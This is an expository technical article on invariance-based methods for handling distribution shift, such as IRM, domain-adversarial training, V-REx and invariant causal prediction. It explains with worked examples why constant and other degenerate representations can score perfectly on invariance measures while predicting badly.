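# Constant Representations and the Trade-off Between Invariance and Accuracy Under Distribution Shift

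## Distribution shift and the kinds of invariance

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a machine-learning model learns from and the data it later has to handle. Standard learning theory assumes that both come from the same probability distribution, so a model that makes few errors on held-out training data should make few errors in use. This assumption often fails in deployment. When a diagnostic model moves to a hospital with a different scanner, or a wildlife camera is set up in a different forest, accuracy drops, sometimes below chance. One popular remedy is to train the model so that its internal features behave the same way in every source of training data, in the hope that they will also do so in a new one. Researchers call this property invariance. Enforcing it often reduces accuracy on the training data, and features that take the same value for every input satisfy it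 even though they are useless for prediction.

### Cows, camels and risk

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) used images from twenty camera traps, the unattended cameras that ecologists use to monitor animals, to test whether a system trained at a few locations would work at new ones. The system did poorly at the new ones, especially when it had to classify the animal and not just detect it. The paper gives the example of cows, which recognition systems find and label correctly on an Alpine pasture but miss or mislabel on a beach.

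*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turned the cow example into a thought experiment that the field still uses. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most of camels show desert. A network trained to tell the animals apart can do well by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", without using any features of the animal.

Some notation makes the failure precise. An environment, which many papers call a domain, is one source of data with its own distribution: a camera, a hospital, a country. Most modern models work in two stages. A representation g turns the input X into features, Z = g(X), and a final predictor w turns the features into an answer, so that the whole model is f(X) = w(g(X)). The risk of f in environment e is its expected loss there:

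Rᵉ(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with X and Y drawn from environment e.

If the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is ordinary training, pools the data from all training environments and picks the model with the lowest average loss.

Suppose cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another, and camels stand on sand at the same rates. With equal numbers of pictures from each country, a model that uses only the ground is right 85% of the time. If the animals are hard to make out, a model trained with ERM will rely on the ground instead. The ground is a spurious feature because its relation to the label changes between environments. In a country where cows usually stand on sand, the model will mislabel most of them as camels.

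Arjovsky and colleagues built a version of this with handwritten digits, now known as Colored MNIST. The label indicates whether a digit is below five, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random, and each digit is red or green. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. A network trained with ERM scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test, where random guessing would score 50%.

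Average loss is therefore the wrong target for anyone who does not know where the model will go next. The usual alternative is the worst-case risk over all the environments that might turn up, including those absent from training:

R_OOD(f) = max Rᵉ(f), over every possible environment e.

The out-of-distribution (OOD) objective depends heavily on which environments count as possible. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep-learning theory, points out that the objective is impossible to meet if the set of environments is wide enough to include arbitrary labels, while a narrow set may miss the shift that matters.

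A small regression from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how far average and worst-case risk can pull apart. A feature X₁ causes the outcome Y, and Y in turn causes a feature X₂:

Y = X₁ + noise of variance σ², and X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1,

where X₁ also has variance σ². In one training environment σ² is 10 and in the other it is 20. Because X₂ is a nearly clean copy of Y, least squares with both features gives it a coefficient of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, and gives X₁ almost nothing. Now imagine an environment in which someone sets X₂ to a million regardless of Y. The prediction is off by roughly nine hundred thousand, and a larger setting would make it worse without limit. A regression on X₁ alone fits the training data less well, but its coefficient is 1 in every environment, and its risk stays finite as long as the noise in Y does.

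### Why stability might carry over

The argument for trusting such a coefficient is that it probably reflects an underlying mechanism. A cow has the same shape wherever it stands, whereas its surroundings depend on who took the photograph and where. If a relation survives a change of country, camera and season, it most likely comes from something those changes do not affect. Arjovsky and colleagues draw a comparison with physics, where the apple and the planets obey the same equations once physicists describe them in the right variables. That is a reason to expect the equations to hold elsewhere.

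This argument is plausible rather than proven, and it depends heavily on which environments are in the training set. If cows had stood on grass 85% of the time in both countries, nothing in the data would have shown that grass was unreliable. Zhao also states a hard limit as a proposition. If the new environment contains inputs that never occur in training, two labelling rules can agree on every training example but disagree on those inputs, so no method that uses only the training data can be correct under both rules.

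How much a method must assume depends on the data available to it. In domain adaptation, the learner has labelled data from the training environments and unlabelled inputs from the target environment, where the model will be used. In domain generalization, it has no data from the target. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes generalization as closer to real prediction problems, because most real shifts are unforeseen. It is also harder, because the learner has to assume some statistical regularity that it cannot check against the target.

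Unlabelled target data can buy a surprising amount. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, work out a case in which the relation between features and label itself changes. Take a disease with a measurable consequence, and suppose that among patients with a given value x of some other feature, the consequence averages a for the sick and b for the healthy, in every hospital. A new hospital supplies no diagnoses, but it does supply the overall average m among patients with that x. If p is the share of them who are sick, then m = pa + (1 − p)b, and so

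p = (m − b) / (a − b).

If a and b differ, we can calculate the hospital's own disease rate at x without any labels. A domain-generalization method could not do this, because m comes from the target domain.

### Three things to hold fixed

Invariance needs an object, and methods disagree about what should stay the same. Let P₁ and P₂ be the distributions in two environments.

Marginal invariance requires the features to have the same distribution in both:

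P₁(Z) = P₂(Z).

The best-known method for making representations indistinguishable across environments is domain-adversarial training, which *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova et al., 2015) developed for domain adaptation. Two classifiers share one representation: a label predictor, which predicts the class, and a domain classifier, which predicts the environment the example came from. Each classifier is trained to reduce its own errors, while the representation is trained to help the label predictor and hinder the domain classifier. A layer between the representation and the domain classifier passes features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by a negative number on the way back, so training removes information that would have helped the domain classifier.

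Marginal invariance, which requires features to have the same distribution in every domain, can limit accuracy when class proportions differ between domains. Suppose half the patients are sick in the source hospital and 90% in the target. Equal feature distributions force the model to diagnose the disease equally often in both. If it is always right in the source, it calls half of the target patients sick. Its accuracy there is then at most 60%, because even if all of its positive diagnoses are correct, only one in five of its negative ones can be. Arjovsky and colleagues, who give this example, put the maximum at 20%, which does not follow from their numbers. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a general trade-off of this kind. It also gives a counterexample in which adaptation fails despite marginal invariance and low source error.

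Class-conditional invariance compares like with like. It requires the features of sick patients to have the same distribution in both hospitals, and likewise those of healthy patients:

P₁(Z | Y = y) = P₂(Z | Y = y), for every label y.

Conditional alignment methods match the feature distributions separately within each class. One example is C-DANN, a variant of domain-adversarial training that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include in their comparison. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls plain marginal matching fundamentally flawed when class proportions differ. Matching within classes requires labels, which a domain-generalization learner has for all its training environments but a domain-adaptation learner lacks for the target.

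Predictive invariance turns the condition around. It requires a given feature value to mean the same thing in both environments:

P₁(Y | Z = z) = P₂(Y | Z = z), for every z that occurs in both.

A weaker version of invariance requires only the conditional means to match, E₁[Y | Z = z] = E₂[Y | Z = z], rather than the full conditional distributions. The two versions are equivalent for a label coded 0 or 1. *Invariant Risk Minimization*, by Arjovsky and colleagues, describes a method of the same name (IRM) for learning a representation on which the same final predictor is optimal in every training environment. For the standard losses, squared error and cross-entropy, this is equivalent to matching the conditional means. On Colored MNIST, a network trained with IRM reached 70.8% accuracy in training and 66.9% in the test, where it did far better than ERM.

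Papers sometimes use similar names for different kinds of invariance. *On the benefits of representation regularization in invariance based domain generalization* (Shui, Wang and Gagné, 2021) uses "label conditional" for invariance of P(Y | Z). *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) uses nearly the same phrase for invariance of P(Z | Y).

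The demands differ even for a single yes-or-no medical reading Z, where Z = 1 means positive. In hospital A, half the patients are sick, half the readings are positive, and the reading agrees with the diagnosis 90% of the time. Hospital B can differ from hospital A in several ways.

| Hospital | P(Z = 1) | P(Z = 1) among the sick / the healthy | P(sick) if Z = 1 / if Z = 0 | Invariance that holds between A and B |
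|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.90 / 0.10 | |
| B, where 90% of patients are sick | 0.82 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.99 / 0.50 | class-conditional only |
| B, where 90% of readings are positive | 0.90 | 0.99 / 0.50 | 0.90 / 0.10 | predictive only |
| B, where the reading agrees only 80% of the time | 0.50 | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.80 / 0.20 | marginal only |

The hospital with the less reliable reading has the same structure as the cows and camels example. Green ground appears in half the pictures from each country, so a representation that records only the ground satisfies marginal invariance exactly. The hospital with more positive readings is a problem for conditional alignment instead. Arjovsky and colleagues show that when only the distribution of a discrete input changes, conditional alignment will almost surely rule out every nonzero representation that has predictive invariance,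 including one that passes the input through unchanged.

Some of the conflict disappears when the classes are equally common in every environment. Shui and colleagues prove that class-conditional invariance then implies the other two kinds of invariance, because P(Z | Y) and P(Y) together determine the joint distribution of features and labels. They suggest resampling the training data to balance it. Colored MNIST is already balanced, and Arjovsky and colleagues concede that conditional alignment could in principle solve it as well as IRM does.

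Outside such cases, the right choice depends on how the data came about. Wang and Veitch observe that the various notions of invariance "often directly contradict one another" and match each to a causal structure. Their leading example is a system that screened photographs of the retina for diabetic damage in eleven clinics in Thailand, where lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops all affected the pictures. The disease shapes the image, so the part of the image that lighting does not affect has the same distribution across clinics within each diagnosis, which is class-conditional invariance. Predictive invariance holds when a model predicts disease from a broad set of medical tests and patient demographics distort those tests differently in each hospital, because the stable part then consists of the causes of the disease. Marginal invariance fits their example of product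 reviews, where the association between cheerful reviewers and cheerful readers is stronger for books than for electronics, but the part of the text that cheerfulness does not affect has the same distribution for both.

A practitioner who knows the causal story can pick the matching formula. However, none of the formulas includes informativeness, which is how well Z separates the labels. Each formula requires only that a quantity be equal across environments. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, note that mapping every input to the same value may satisfy predictive invariance, and Zhao lists collapse to "invariant but uninformative features" among the failures of invariant training. A separate requirement is therefore needed to make the representation useful. The problem is how to add this requirement, and how invariant a model's representation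 can be before it loses the information needed for prediction.

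## Why a constant representation gets a perfect score

Suppose the medical instrument in hospitals A and B jams and shows 7 for every patient. The reading is now a constant representation, Z = g(X) = 7 for every X. It is useless for diagnosis, but nobody could tell from it which hospital it came from. An invariance score is a number that measures how much a representation or predictor differs between environments, where zero is perfect. Most of these scores measure little more than whether the environment can be identified from the representation. Some also involve the label, and a constant can fail those, though less often than one might hope.

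### Distances between feature distributions

The usual score for marginal invariance is a distance between the feature distributions of two environments. A constant representation maps every input to a single point c, so the two distributions are identical and every such distance is zero. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* gives this argument for any two environments and lists three commonly used distances.

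The H-divergence starts from a set H of yes-or-no classifiers and finds the one whose share of "yes" answers differs most between the environments:

d_H(P₁, P₂) = max |P₁(h(Z) = 1) − P₂(h(Z) = 1)|, over every h in H.

When Z is always c, each classifier gives the same answer to every example, so its share of "yes" answers is 0 in both environments or 1 in both. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) replaces classifiers with smooth real-valued functions and takes the largest difference in their averages between environments. For a constant, the average of any function f is f(c) in both environments, so the MMD is 0. The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to move the mass of one distribution onto the other. It is also 0, because all the mass is at c in both environments.

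A constant representation gets an H-divergence of zero however sensitive the test is. If H contains only the two classifiers that ignore their input, the divergence is zero for any pair of distributions. If H contains every possible classifier, the divergence is zero only for identical distributions, but a constant representation makes the distributions identical, so it still gets zero. Domain-adversarial training has the same weakness because its domain classifier estimates a distance of this kind. If the classifier's only input is the number 7, it can do no better than guess the larger hospital every time.

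Any predictor that uses a constant representation gives every patient the same answer. If half of the patients in the target hospital are sick, it is wrong about half of the patients, even where a classifier with access to the original input would make almost no mistakes. One objection, which the paper includes, is that such a predictor would usually do badly in the source hospital too, so anyone who checked the source error would notice. This objection is fair, and the example shows only that features can have a distance of zero and still be useless.

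### Classes, information and altered images

The class-conditional distances, which compare patients with the same diagnosis across the two hospitals, are also zero, because every patient gets a 7, sick or healthy.

Mutual information gives the same result. I(Z; E) is the amount by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about the environment E. It is at least zero and at most the entropy of Z, which measures how unpredictable Z is. A constant has zero entropy, so I(Z; E) = 0, and I(Z; E | Y) = 0 for the same reason. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) proves that the conditional version is zero for a pair of environments exactly when the class-conditional feature distributions match. However, the entropy bound limits Z's information about any variable, including the label, so I(Z; Y) is also zero.

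In practice Nguyen and colleagues compute a smoothed relative of the Wasserstein distance, and this score can put a constant ahead of a perfectly aligned representation. Within each class, it pairs the features from one environment with those from another and minimizes

average squared distance within pairs + ε × (divergence of the pairing from a random one).

If two environments have the same feature distribution but the features vary from patient to patient, the total is still positive. Pairing each point with an identical point in the other environment makes the distances zero, but the other term is then positive because the pairing is far from random. Random pairing makes that term zero but leaves the distances. The total reaches zero only if all the features within a class coincide, as they do for a constant representation. They would also coincide for an ideal representation that gave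 each class its own point, so the score rewards tight classes but gives no extra reward for merging them.

Some scores don't require data from different environments. We crop a picture x or change its brightness to get t(x), then measure the distance between the representations g(x) and g(t(x)). These changes, called data augmentation, substitute for a change of camera. If g maps every picture to the same value c, the distance is always ‖c − c‖ = 0.

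### When the labels give a constant away

A constant can fail predictive invariance, even in the weaker version that compares only average labels. It has only one value, so learning it adds nothing to what we knew, and E[Y | Z = c] is simply E[Y]. The condition becomes

E₁[Y] = E₂[Y].

If 50% of patients in hospital A and 90% in hospital B are sick, the jammed reading goes with a different chance of disease in each hospital, so it fails the invariance test. Creager and colleagues measure violations by the squared difference between the average outcomes in the two environments, which is (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16 here. Patel (2026) shows in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* that a constant passes the stronger version of the test, which compares whole distributions, exactly when Y has the same distribution in every environment.

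A constant can pass the test on averages but fail the test on distributions. In the regression of Arjovsky and colleagues, where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, Y averages zero in both training environments, but its variance is 20 in one and 40 in the other. Arjovsky and colleagues remark that in this example the regression of Y on no features at all is "invariant, but of weak predictive power". Whether a constant passes even the test on averages depends on which environments are included. If someone fixes X₁ at 5, Y averages 5, and the best constant is no longer zero.

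A constant representation can fail this condition only if the label distribution differs between environments, and in many datasets it does not. The classes in Colored MNIST are balanced in every environment, so every constant passes. Resampling to balance the classes, as Shui and colleagues suggest, has the side effect of letting constants pass.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, consider a stricter condition, which requires the joint distribution of Z and Y to match across environments. This does not solve the problem either, because no representation can satisfy it if the label proportions differ. They note that in some other problems it excludes the intuitively correct predictor and leaves only a trivial constant.

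### The null representation

Finding a representation on which one predictor is optimal everywhere means solving one optimization problem inside another, which is hard. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore train with a simpler penalty, called IRMv1. The output Φ(X) of the model is already its prediction. IRMv1 multiplies this output by a dummy number w, fixed at 1, and measures how fast the risk would change if w did:

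penalty in environment e = (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)².

If the slope is zero, no rescaling of the predictions would reduce the risk in that environment. Fixing w stops a model from shrinking its features and enlarging w to compensate, which would drive the penalty towards zero without changing any prediction.

Now let Φ always return c, and let the loss be half the squared error. Then

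Rᵉ(w·c) = ½ E[(wc − Y)²],

the slope at w = 1 is c(c − E[Y]), and the penalty is

c²(c − E[Y])².

The penalty for an environment is zero in two cases. The first is c = E[Y], the best constant prediction for that environment. A nonzero c can meet this condition in every environment only if the average label is the same in all of them. The second is c = 0, which gives zero penalty whatever the labels are, because multiplying zero by w can't improve the prediction. With the logistic loss, the penalty is also always zero at c = 0, and at any other c it is zero only if c equals the log-odds of the label.

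Suppose we code sick patients as 1 and healthy ones as 0, and again 50% of patients are sick in hospital A and 90% in hospital B. A constant prediction of 0.7 has a penalty of 0.7² × 0.2² = 0.0196 in each hospital. A constant prediction of 0, which declares everyone healthy, has no penalty, but its risk is higher in both hospitals (0.25 compared with 0.145 in A, and 0.45 compared with 0.065 in B).

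This defect is in the penalty, not the condition behind it. As Patel notes, that condition depends only on the information in the representation, so relabelling the features changes nothing and all constants are equivalent. IRMv1 treats 0 differently from other constants because its final predictor can multiply the representation but not add to it. A predictor that could return any number would replace 0 with E[Y], so its output would have to change between hospitals.

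Arjovsky and colleagues knew about this case, which they call the null representation. They write that every linear predictor on top of it is optimal among linear predictors in every environment, although the result is not truly invariant when E[Y] differs from zero. For linear models under squared error, the coefficient vectors that satisfy the condition in one environment form an ellipsoid, and all the ellipsoids pass through the origin, where every coefficient is zero. They argue that the training objective also includes the ordinary risk, which would rule out the null predictor. Whether it does so in a given problem depends on the penalty's weight.

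### Equal risk everywhere

Another approach compares how well a predictor does in each environment. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes a method called V-REx, which minimizes

β · Var(R¹(f), …, Rᵐ(f)) + R¹(f) + … + Rᵐ(f),

where m is the number of training environments and β sets how much the variance counts. The variance is zero only if the risk is the same everywhere, so a constant passes when it is equally bad in all environments.

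A constant can fail this test. In the regression with X₁ and X₂, always predicting 0 gives a squared-error risk of 20 in one training environment and 40 in the other. But the correct predictor, X₁, also fails, with risks of 10 and 20, while the spurious predictor, X₂, passes with a risk of 1 in both.

For yes-or-no labels, some constant prediction always passes. If we code the labels as −1 and +1, a prediction of 0 has a loss of ½ on every patient, so its risk is ½ in each hospital whatever share of the patients is sick. Under cross-entropy, a predicted probability of one half always has a loss of log 2. A constant can fail only if it favours one answer. For instance, calling every patient sick gives an error rate of 50% in hospital A and 10% in hospital B. The paper acknowledges that the method does not distinguish a model that fits poorly from data that are inherently noisy, so it can force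 a model to make "equally bad predictions everywhere".

| Invariance score | What it compares between environments | When a constant c gets zero |
|---|---|---|
| H-divergence, MMD, Wasserstein | Distribution of Z | Always |
| The same distances within each class | Distribution of Z given Y | Always |
| Mutual information with the environment, given the label or not | Dependence of Z on the environment | Always |
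| Change under data augmentation | Features of an image before and after a change | Always |
| Same mean label given Z | E[Y given Z] | Only if E[Y] is equal everywhere |
| Same label distribution given Z | P(Y given Z) | Only if P(Y) is equal everywhere |
| IRMv1 penalty, half squared error | Slope of the risk when predictions are rescaled | Always if c = 0; otherwise only if c = E[Y] everywhere |
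| Variance of risk (V-REx) | Risk | Only if the risk of c is equal everywhere |

### The empty set in invariant causal prediction

The same problem arose in statistics before IRM existed, and the solution there was to give no answer. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) looks for the direct causes of Y among a list of measured variables. For each subset S of the list, the method regresses Y on the variables in S and tests whether the coefficients and the spread of the errors are the same in all environments. It accepts S if the test finds no difference, then returns the variables that appear in every accepted set.

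If no environment interferes with Y itself, the set of its true direct causes is invariant, and a test at the 5% level wrongly rejects this set at most 5% of the time. Whenever the method accepts the true set, the intersection contains only variables from that set. So with a probability of at least 95%, every variable in the intersection is a direct cause of Y.

Invariant causal prediction also tests the empty set of predictors. Regressing Y on no variables leaves only an intercept, which is a constant prediction, and it passes if Y has the same distribution in every environment. The method returns the intersection of all accepted sets, so accepting the empty set makes it return no variables. With a single environment there is nothing to compare, so the empty set is always invariant. As Peters and colleagues point out, the guarantee against returning false causes still holds when the method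 returns no variables.

Data from gene-knockout experiments show how a constant can fail. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied clearly more in the experiments with interventions than in the observational data, so Peters and colleagues could reject the empty set. They found no significant difference once they accounted for the activity of the gene YPL273W. Based on these tests alone, the method returns YPL273W unless it also accepts a set without that gene, in which case it returns nothing.

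Whether the empty set passes therefore depends on what the environments change. *Active Invariant Causal Prediction* (2020) proves that the empty set is not stable if some environment includes an intervention on an ancestor of Y (a direct or indirect cause). Interventions on the effects of Y don't change the distribution of Y, so they can expose a spurious feature but can't rule out a constant.

*Invariant Ancestry Search* (2022) tries to recover more variables than invariant causal prediction by taking the union of all minimally invariant sets, which are the invariant sets with no smaller invariant set inside them. This union always contains the output of invariant causal prediction. But the empty set lies inside every other set, so if it is invariant, it is the only minimally invariant set and the union is empty too.

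Patel ran simulations with 1,000 candidate variables, four true causes and five environments. At a sample size of 500, the test wrongly accepted so many sets that their intersection was typically empty. At 2,000, the overlap between the output and the true causes reached 0.41, where 1 is a perfect match. It dropped to 0.15 when the environments only weakly distinguished the full set of causes from incomplete sets, and to 0.03 when they did not distinguish them, because the method returned close to nothing. An empty set contains no false causes, so it is sometimes useful to someone who wants to know the causes of Y, but someone who needs to predict Y from it can only predict a constant.

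### Two bits and three predictors

Kamath and colleagues reduce Colored MNIST to an example small enough to work out by hand. The label Y is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and two bits, X₁ and X₂, represent the digit's shape and colour. As in Colored MNIST, the shape disagrees with the label 25% of the time in every environment, while the colour disagrees with it 10% and 20% of the time in the two training environments and 90% of the time in the test environment. The loss is half the squared error.

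Consider three predictors. The constant 0 has a loss of ½ on every example. The predictor 0.5·X₁ uses only the shape. It misses the label by 0.5 when the shape is right and by 1.5 when it is wrong, so its loss is

½ (0.75 × 0.5² + 0.25 × 1.5²) = 0.375

in every environment, because colour does not enter into it. ERM uses both bits. It predicts about 0.89 if both are +1 and −0.31 if the shape is +1 and the colour −1, with the signs reversed in the mirror-image cases. Its sign always follows the colour.

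| Predictor | Loss, colour wrong 10% (training) | Loss, colour wrong 20% (training) | Loss, colour wrong 90% (test) | IRMv1 penalty in each training environment | Variance of training losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5·X₁ | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| ERM | 0.167 | 0.269 | 0.985 | 0.0018 | 0.0026 |

The constant and the shape predictor tie on every invariance score. Each shape is equally common and equally reliable in both training environments, so 0.5·X₁ satisfies all three kinds of invariance, and recolouring the digits would not change its output. The constant passes the tests that involve labels because half of the labels are +1 in every environment. Invariant causal prediction would accept both the empty set and the set containing only X₁, and would return their intersection, which is empty.

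More training environments of this kind would not break the tie. Kamath and colleagues prove that if a predictor is invariant across two of these environments, and the colour is more reliable in one than in the other, then it is invariant across all of them. The only such predictors are the constant 0 and 0.5·X₁.

The training loss is 0.375 for 0.5·X₁ and 0.5 for the constant, but ERM has a lower average than both, at 0.218. In the test environment, ERM predicts the wrong sign 90% of the time, and its loss is almost twice that of the constant. So neither invariance nor training loss alone singles out 0.5·X₁, the best of the three predictors. IRM as originally defined does select it, because it takes the predictor with the lowest training loss among those that are exactly invariant.

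Exact invariance rarely holds in a finite sample, however. To imitate sampling error, Kamath and colleagues shifted the error rates slightly in three training environments, so that the shape was wrong 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% of the time. The best multiples of X₁ are then 0.51, 0.49 and 0.498 respectively, so no multiple except zero is optimal in all three environments. IRM with a linear final predictor returned the constant 0 on these environments.

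## Other representations that score well and predict badly

Banning constant representations, for instance by requiring the features to vary from one patient to the next, does not fix the scores. Many representations that vary also get a perfect or nearly perfect invariance score and then predict badly in a new environment. Most of them predict well in training, so they are harder to spot than a constant representation.

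### Random outputs

Suppose the instrument displays a random number unrelated to the patient. The readings vary, but they have the same distribution in every hospital, for both sick and healthy patients. Every distance between the hospitals' feature distributions is therefore zero, and so is the mutual information between the reading and the hospital.

Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) point out in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* that if a model predicts at random, the average label given its output is also the same in every environment. As with a constant, this is true only if the overall average label is the same in every environment.

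Two scores do rule out random outputs. The distance between a picture's features before and after cropping is positive, because the two draws differ. The IRMv1 penalty is also positive. If Φ is +1 or −1 by the toss of a coin and the loss is half the squared error, the slope of the risk at w = 1 is

E[Φ²] − E[ΦY] = 1 − 0 = 1.

The best multiple of a coin toss is zero, so reducing this penalty leads back to the constant.

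### Shrunken features

Now take a model that does use its input, and let training adjust both the features Z and the final predictor w. Multiply every feature by a small number γ and divide w by γ. The predictions wZ stay exactly the same. The slope of the risk with respect to w, however, changes from

E[Z(wZ − Y)] to γ · E[Z(wZ − Y)],

so the squared slope shrinks by a factor of γ². As Arjovsky and colleagues note, the penalty can approach zero this way with no effect on the risk.

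The ERM model from the two-bit version of Colored MNIST had a penalty of 0.0018 in each training environment. Dividing its features by 10 and setting w to 10 reduces the penalty to 0.000018. The model still relies on colour, and its test loss does not change. IRMv1 prevents this rescaling by fixing w at 1.

Some distances between feature distributions have the same weakness. Shrinking the features by a factor of 1,000 shrinks the Wasserstein distance by the same factor, because the mass has a shorter distance to travel. The MMD also falls if its family of smooth functions stays fixed, since a smooth function hardly changes over a tiny range.

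Rescaling Z need not affect a domain classifier's accuracy. A classifier that separates the hospitals by whether Z exceeds 5 can use whether γZ exceeds 5γ instead, with the same accuracy. The H-divergence is unchanged as long as H contains the rescaled classifiers. In practice, the classifier has to learn the new threshold, and a limit on the size of its weights could prevent this.

Arjovsky and colleagues first considered measuring how far w is from the best predictor in each environment, which has the opposite problem. In their regression, the best coefficients for the spurious feature X₂ were 0.91 and 0.95. Multiplying X₂ by 100 reduces them to 0.0091 and 0.0095. Both are then close to zero, the coefficient of a predictor that ignores X₂, even though X₂ is as useful in training as before.

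*On Invariance Penalties for Risk Minimization* (Khezeli, Blaas and colleagues) proposes a penalty that avoids both problems. For squared error, it equals the extra risk from using the shared predictor instead of the environment's best one. Risk depends only on predictions, so changing the units of the features doesn't change the penalty.

### Features that reveal the environment

Predictive invariance compares labels only at feature values that occur in both environments. If the environments share no feature values, there is nothing to compare, so the condition holds whatever the labels are.

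Suppose each hospital's scanner prints its own logo in the corner of the image, and the representation records only the logo. The model predicts 0.5 for every patient in hospital A and 0.9 for every patient in hospital B, matching the share of sick patients in each. Unlike a single constant, this model matches the average in both hospitals, so its IRMv1 penalty is zero. In a third hospital, the logo gives the model no basis for a prediction. Distances between feature distributions detect the problem, because a domain classifier could identify the hospital from the representation every time.

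Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a variant of Colored MNIST in which this shortcut raises validation accuracy. The label is 1 for 90% of the examples in one training environment, 10% in the other, and 50% in the test environment. Colour depends on both the label and the environment. At one of their strongest settings, a classifier that guesses the environment from the colour and then predicts that environment's more common label would be right 88.3% of the time in validation and 35% in the test. A classifier that uses only shape would be right 75% of the time in both.

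The networks trained with IRM did better than that shortcut but still reached only 49.3% test accuracy. A network trained and tested on grey images reached 73.6%. Adding a penalty for class-conditional differences should help, because the distributions of features that reveal the environment differ across environments within each class. The penalty raised test accuracy from 58.0% to 70.2% when the link between colour and label was weaker, but made no difference when the link was strong.

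Checking training accuracy does not rule out such features. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) gives an example in which the spurious feature is always −2 in one training environment and always 2 in the other. The invariant feature is −3 or −1 in the first environment and 1 or 3 in the second. The label is the sign of the invariant feature, except in a fraction q of cases, where it is flipped. The two features always have the same sign in training, so a classifier that uses the spurious one also has an error rate of q, the lowest possible. In a new environment, its error rate is 50%.

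### Exceptions that training almost never reaches

A model can also score well when the environments overlap, if it predicts badly only on inputs that are extremely rare in training. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) construct such a model in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*.

In their setting, each input contains invariant features Z_c, whose relation to the label is fixed, and environmental features Z_e, whose relation to the label varies. Given the label, both are Gaussian. The environmental features have mean μₑ for one label and −μₑ for the other, and μₑ differs between environments. In high dimensions, nearly all the points of a Gaussian lie at about the same distance from its mean, and the construction relies on this. With 1,000 environmental features of variance 1, that distance is about 32.

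Draw a ball of radius 39 around each of the training means. Fewer than one training example in ten trillion falls outside its own ball. Now define the representation as

g(X) = (Z_c, 0) if Z_e is inside one of the balls, and (Z_c, Z_e) if it is outside all of them,

and use the coefficients that ERM would choose for the final predictor. Inside the balls, the environmental features are replaced by zeros, so the model makes the same predictions as the best invariant predictor. Outside, it makes the same predictions as ERM.

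If at most a fraction p of training examples lie outside the balls, the IRM penalty is at most of order p², up to a factor that grows slowly with the dimension. The risk is also slightly lower than the invariant predictor's, because ERM predicts better on the few examples outside the balls. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that telling the two models apart would take a number of examples exponential in the dimension.

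In a new environment whose mean is far enough from all the training means, almost every input falls outside the balls, so the model behaves like an ERM model just when invariance is needed. If the environmental features there point strongly towards the wrong label, its error rate can exceed 97%.

Khezeli and colleagues explain why the penalty is so small. A slope with respect to a coefficient depends on the size of the feature it multiplies, and here the environmental features are almost always zero, so their coefficients can be badly wrong while barely raising the penalty. Shrinking the features has a similar effect, but these features are rare rather than small. Measuring extra risk removes the effect of units, but it would not reveal this model's flaw either, because such rare inputs contribute almost nothing to the risk.

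Their penalty had mixed results on three small synthetic problems. It was the only method tested that solved the problem modelled on cows and camels, but on another problem only IRMv1 did better than guessing.

### Spurious features that cancel out

Rosenfeld and colleagues also describe a simpler failure that doesn't depend on rare inputs. For example, two spurious features might each have variance 1, with a label that is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The features average 3 and 1 times the label in one training environment, and 1 and 3 times the label in the other. Each feature's relationship to the label changes between environments, but their sum averages 4 times the label and has variance 2 in both.

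The sum does well on every score that compares these environments, because its distribution is the same in both, overall and within each class. The best predictor from the sum and that predictor's risk are therefore also the same. The sign of the sum matches the label 99.8% of the time in these environments. The sign of an invariant feature that averages 1 times the label, also with variance 1, would match it only 84% of the time. In a third environment where the features average −3 and −1 times the label, the sign of the sum is wrong 99.8% of the time.

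The general version of the method searches for a direction along which the ratio of mean to variance is the same in every training environment. Such a direction exists if the means are linearly independent and there are no more training environments than environmental features. Zhao also lists having too few environments as one reason invariance objectives fail.

### Zero training loss

A large network can often fit every training example exactly. If the loss is never negative and the network's loss is zero, rescaling its predictions cannot reduce the loss, so the slope in the IRMv1 penalty is zero. The risk is also zero in every training environment, so the variance of the risks, which V-REx penalizes, is zero too. Both penalties are therefore zero even if the network uses spurious features.

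A training loss near zero also keeps the penalty small. Yoshida and Slavakis prove that if the total training risk is at most δ, the penalty in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L limits how fast the slope can change. For half the squared error, L is the average squared prediction. With predictions of about 1 and a training risk of 0.001, the penalty is therefore at most about 0.002, whichever features the model uses.

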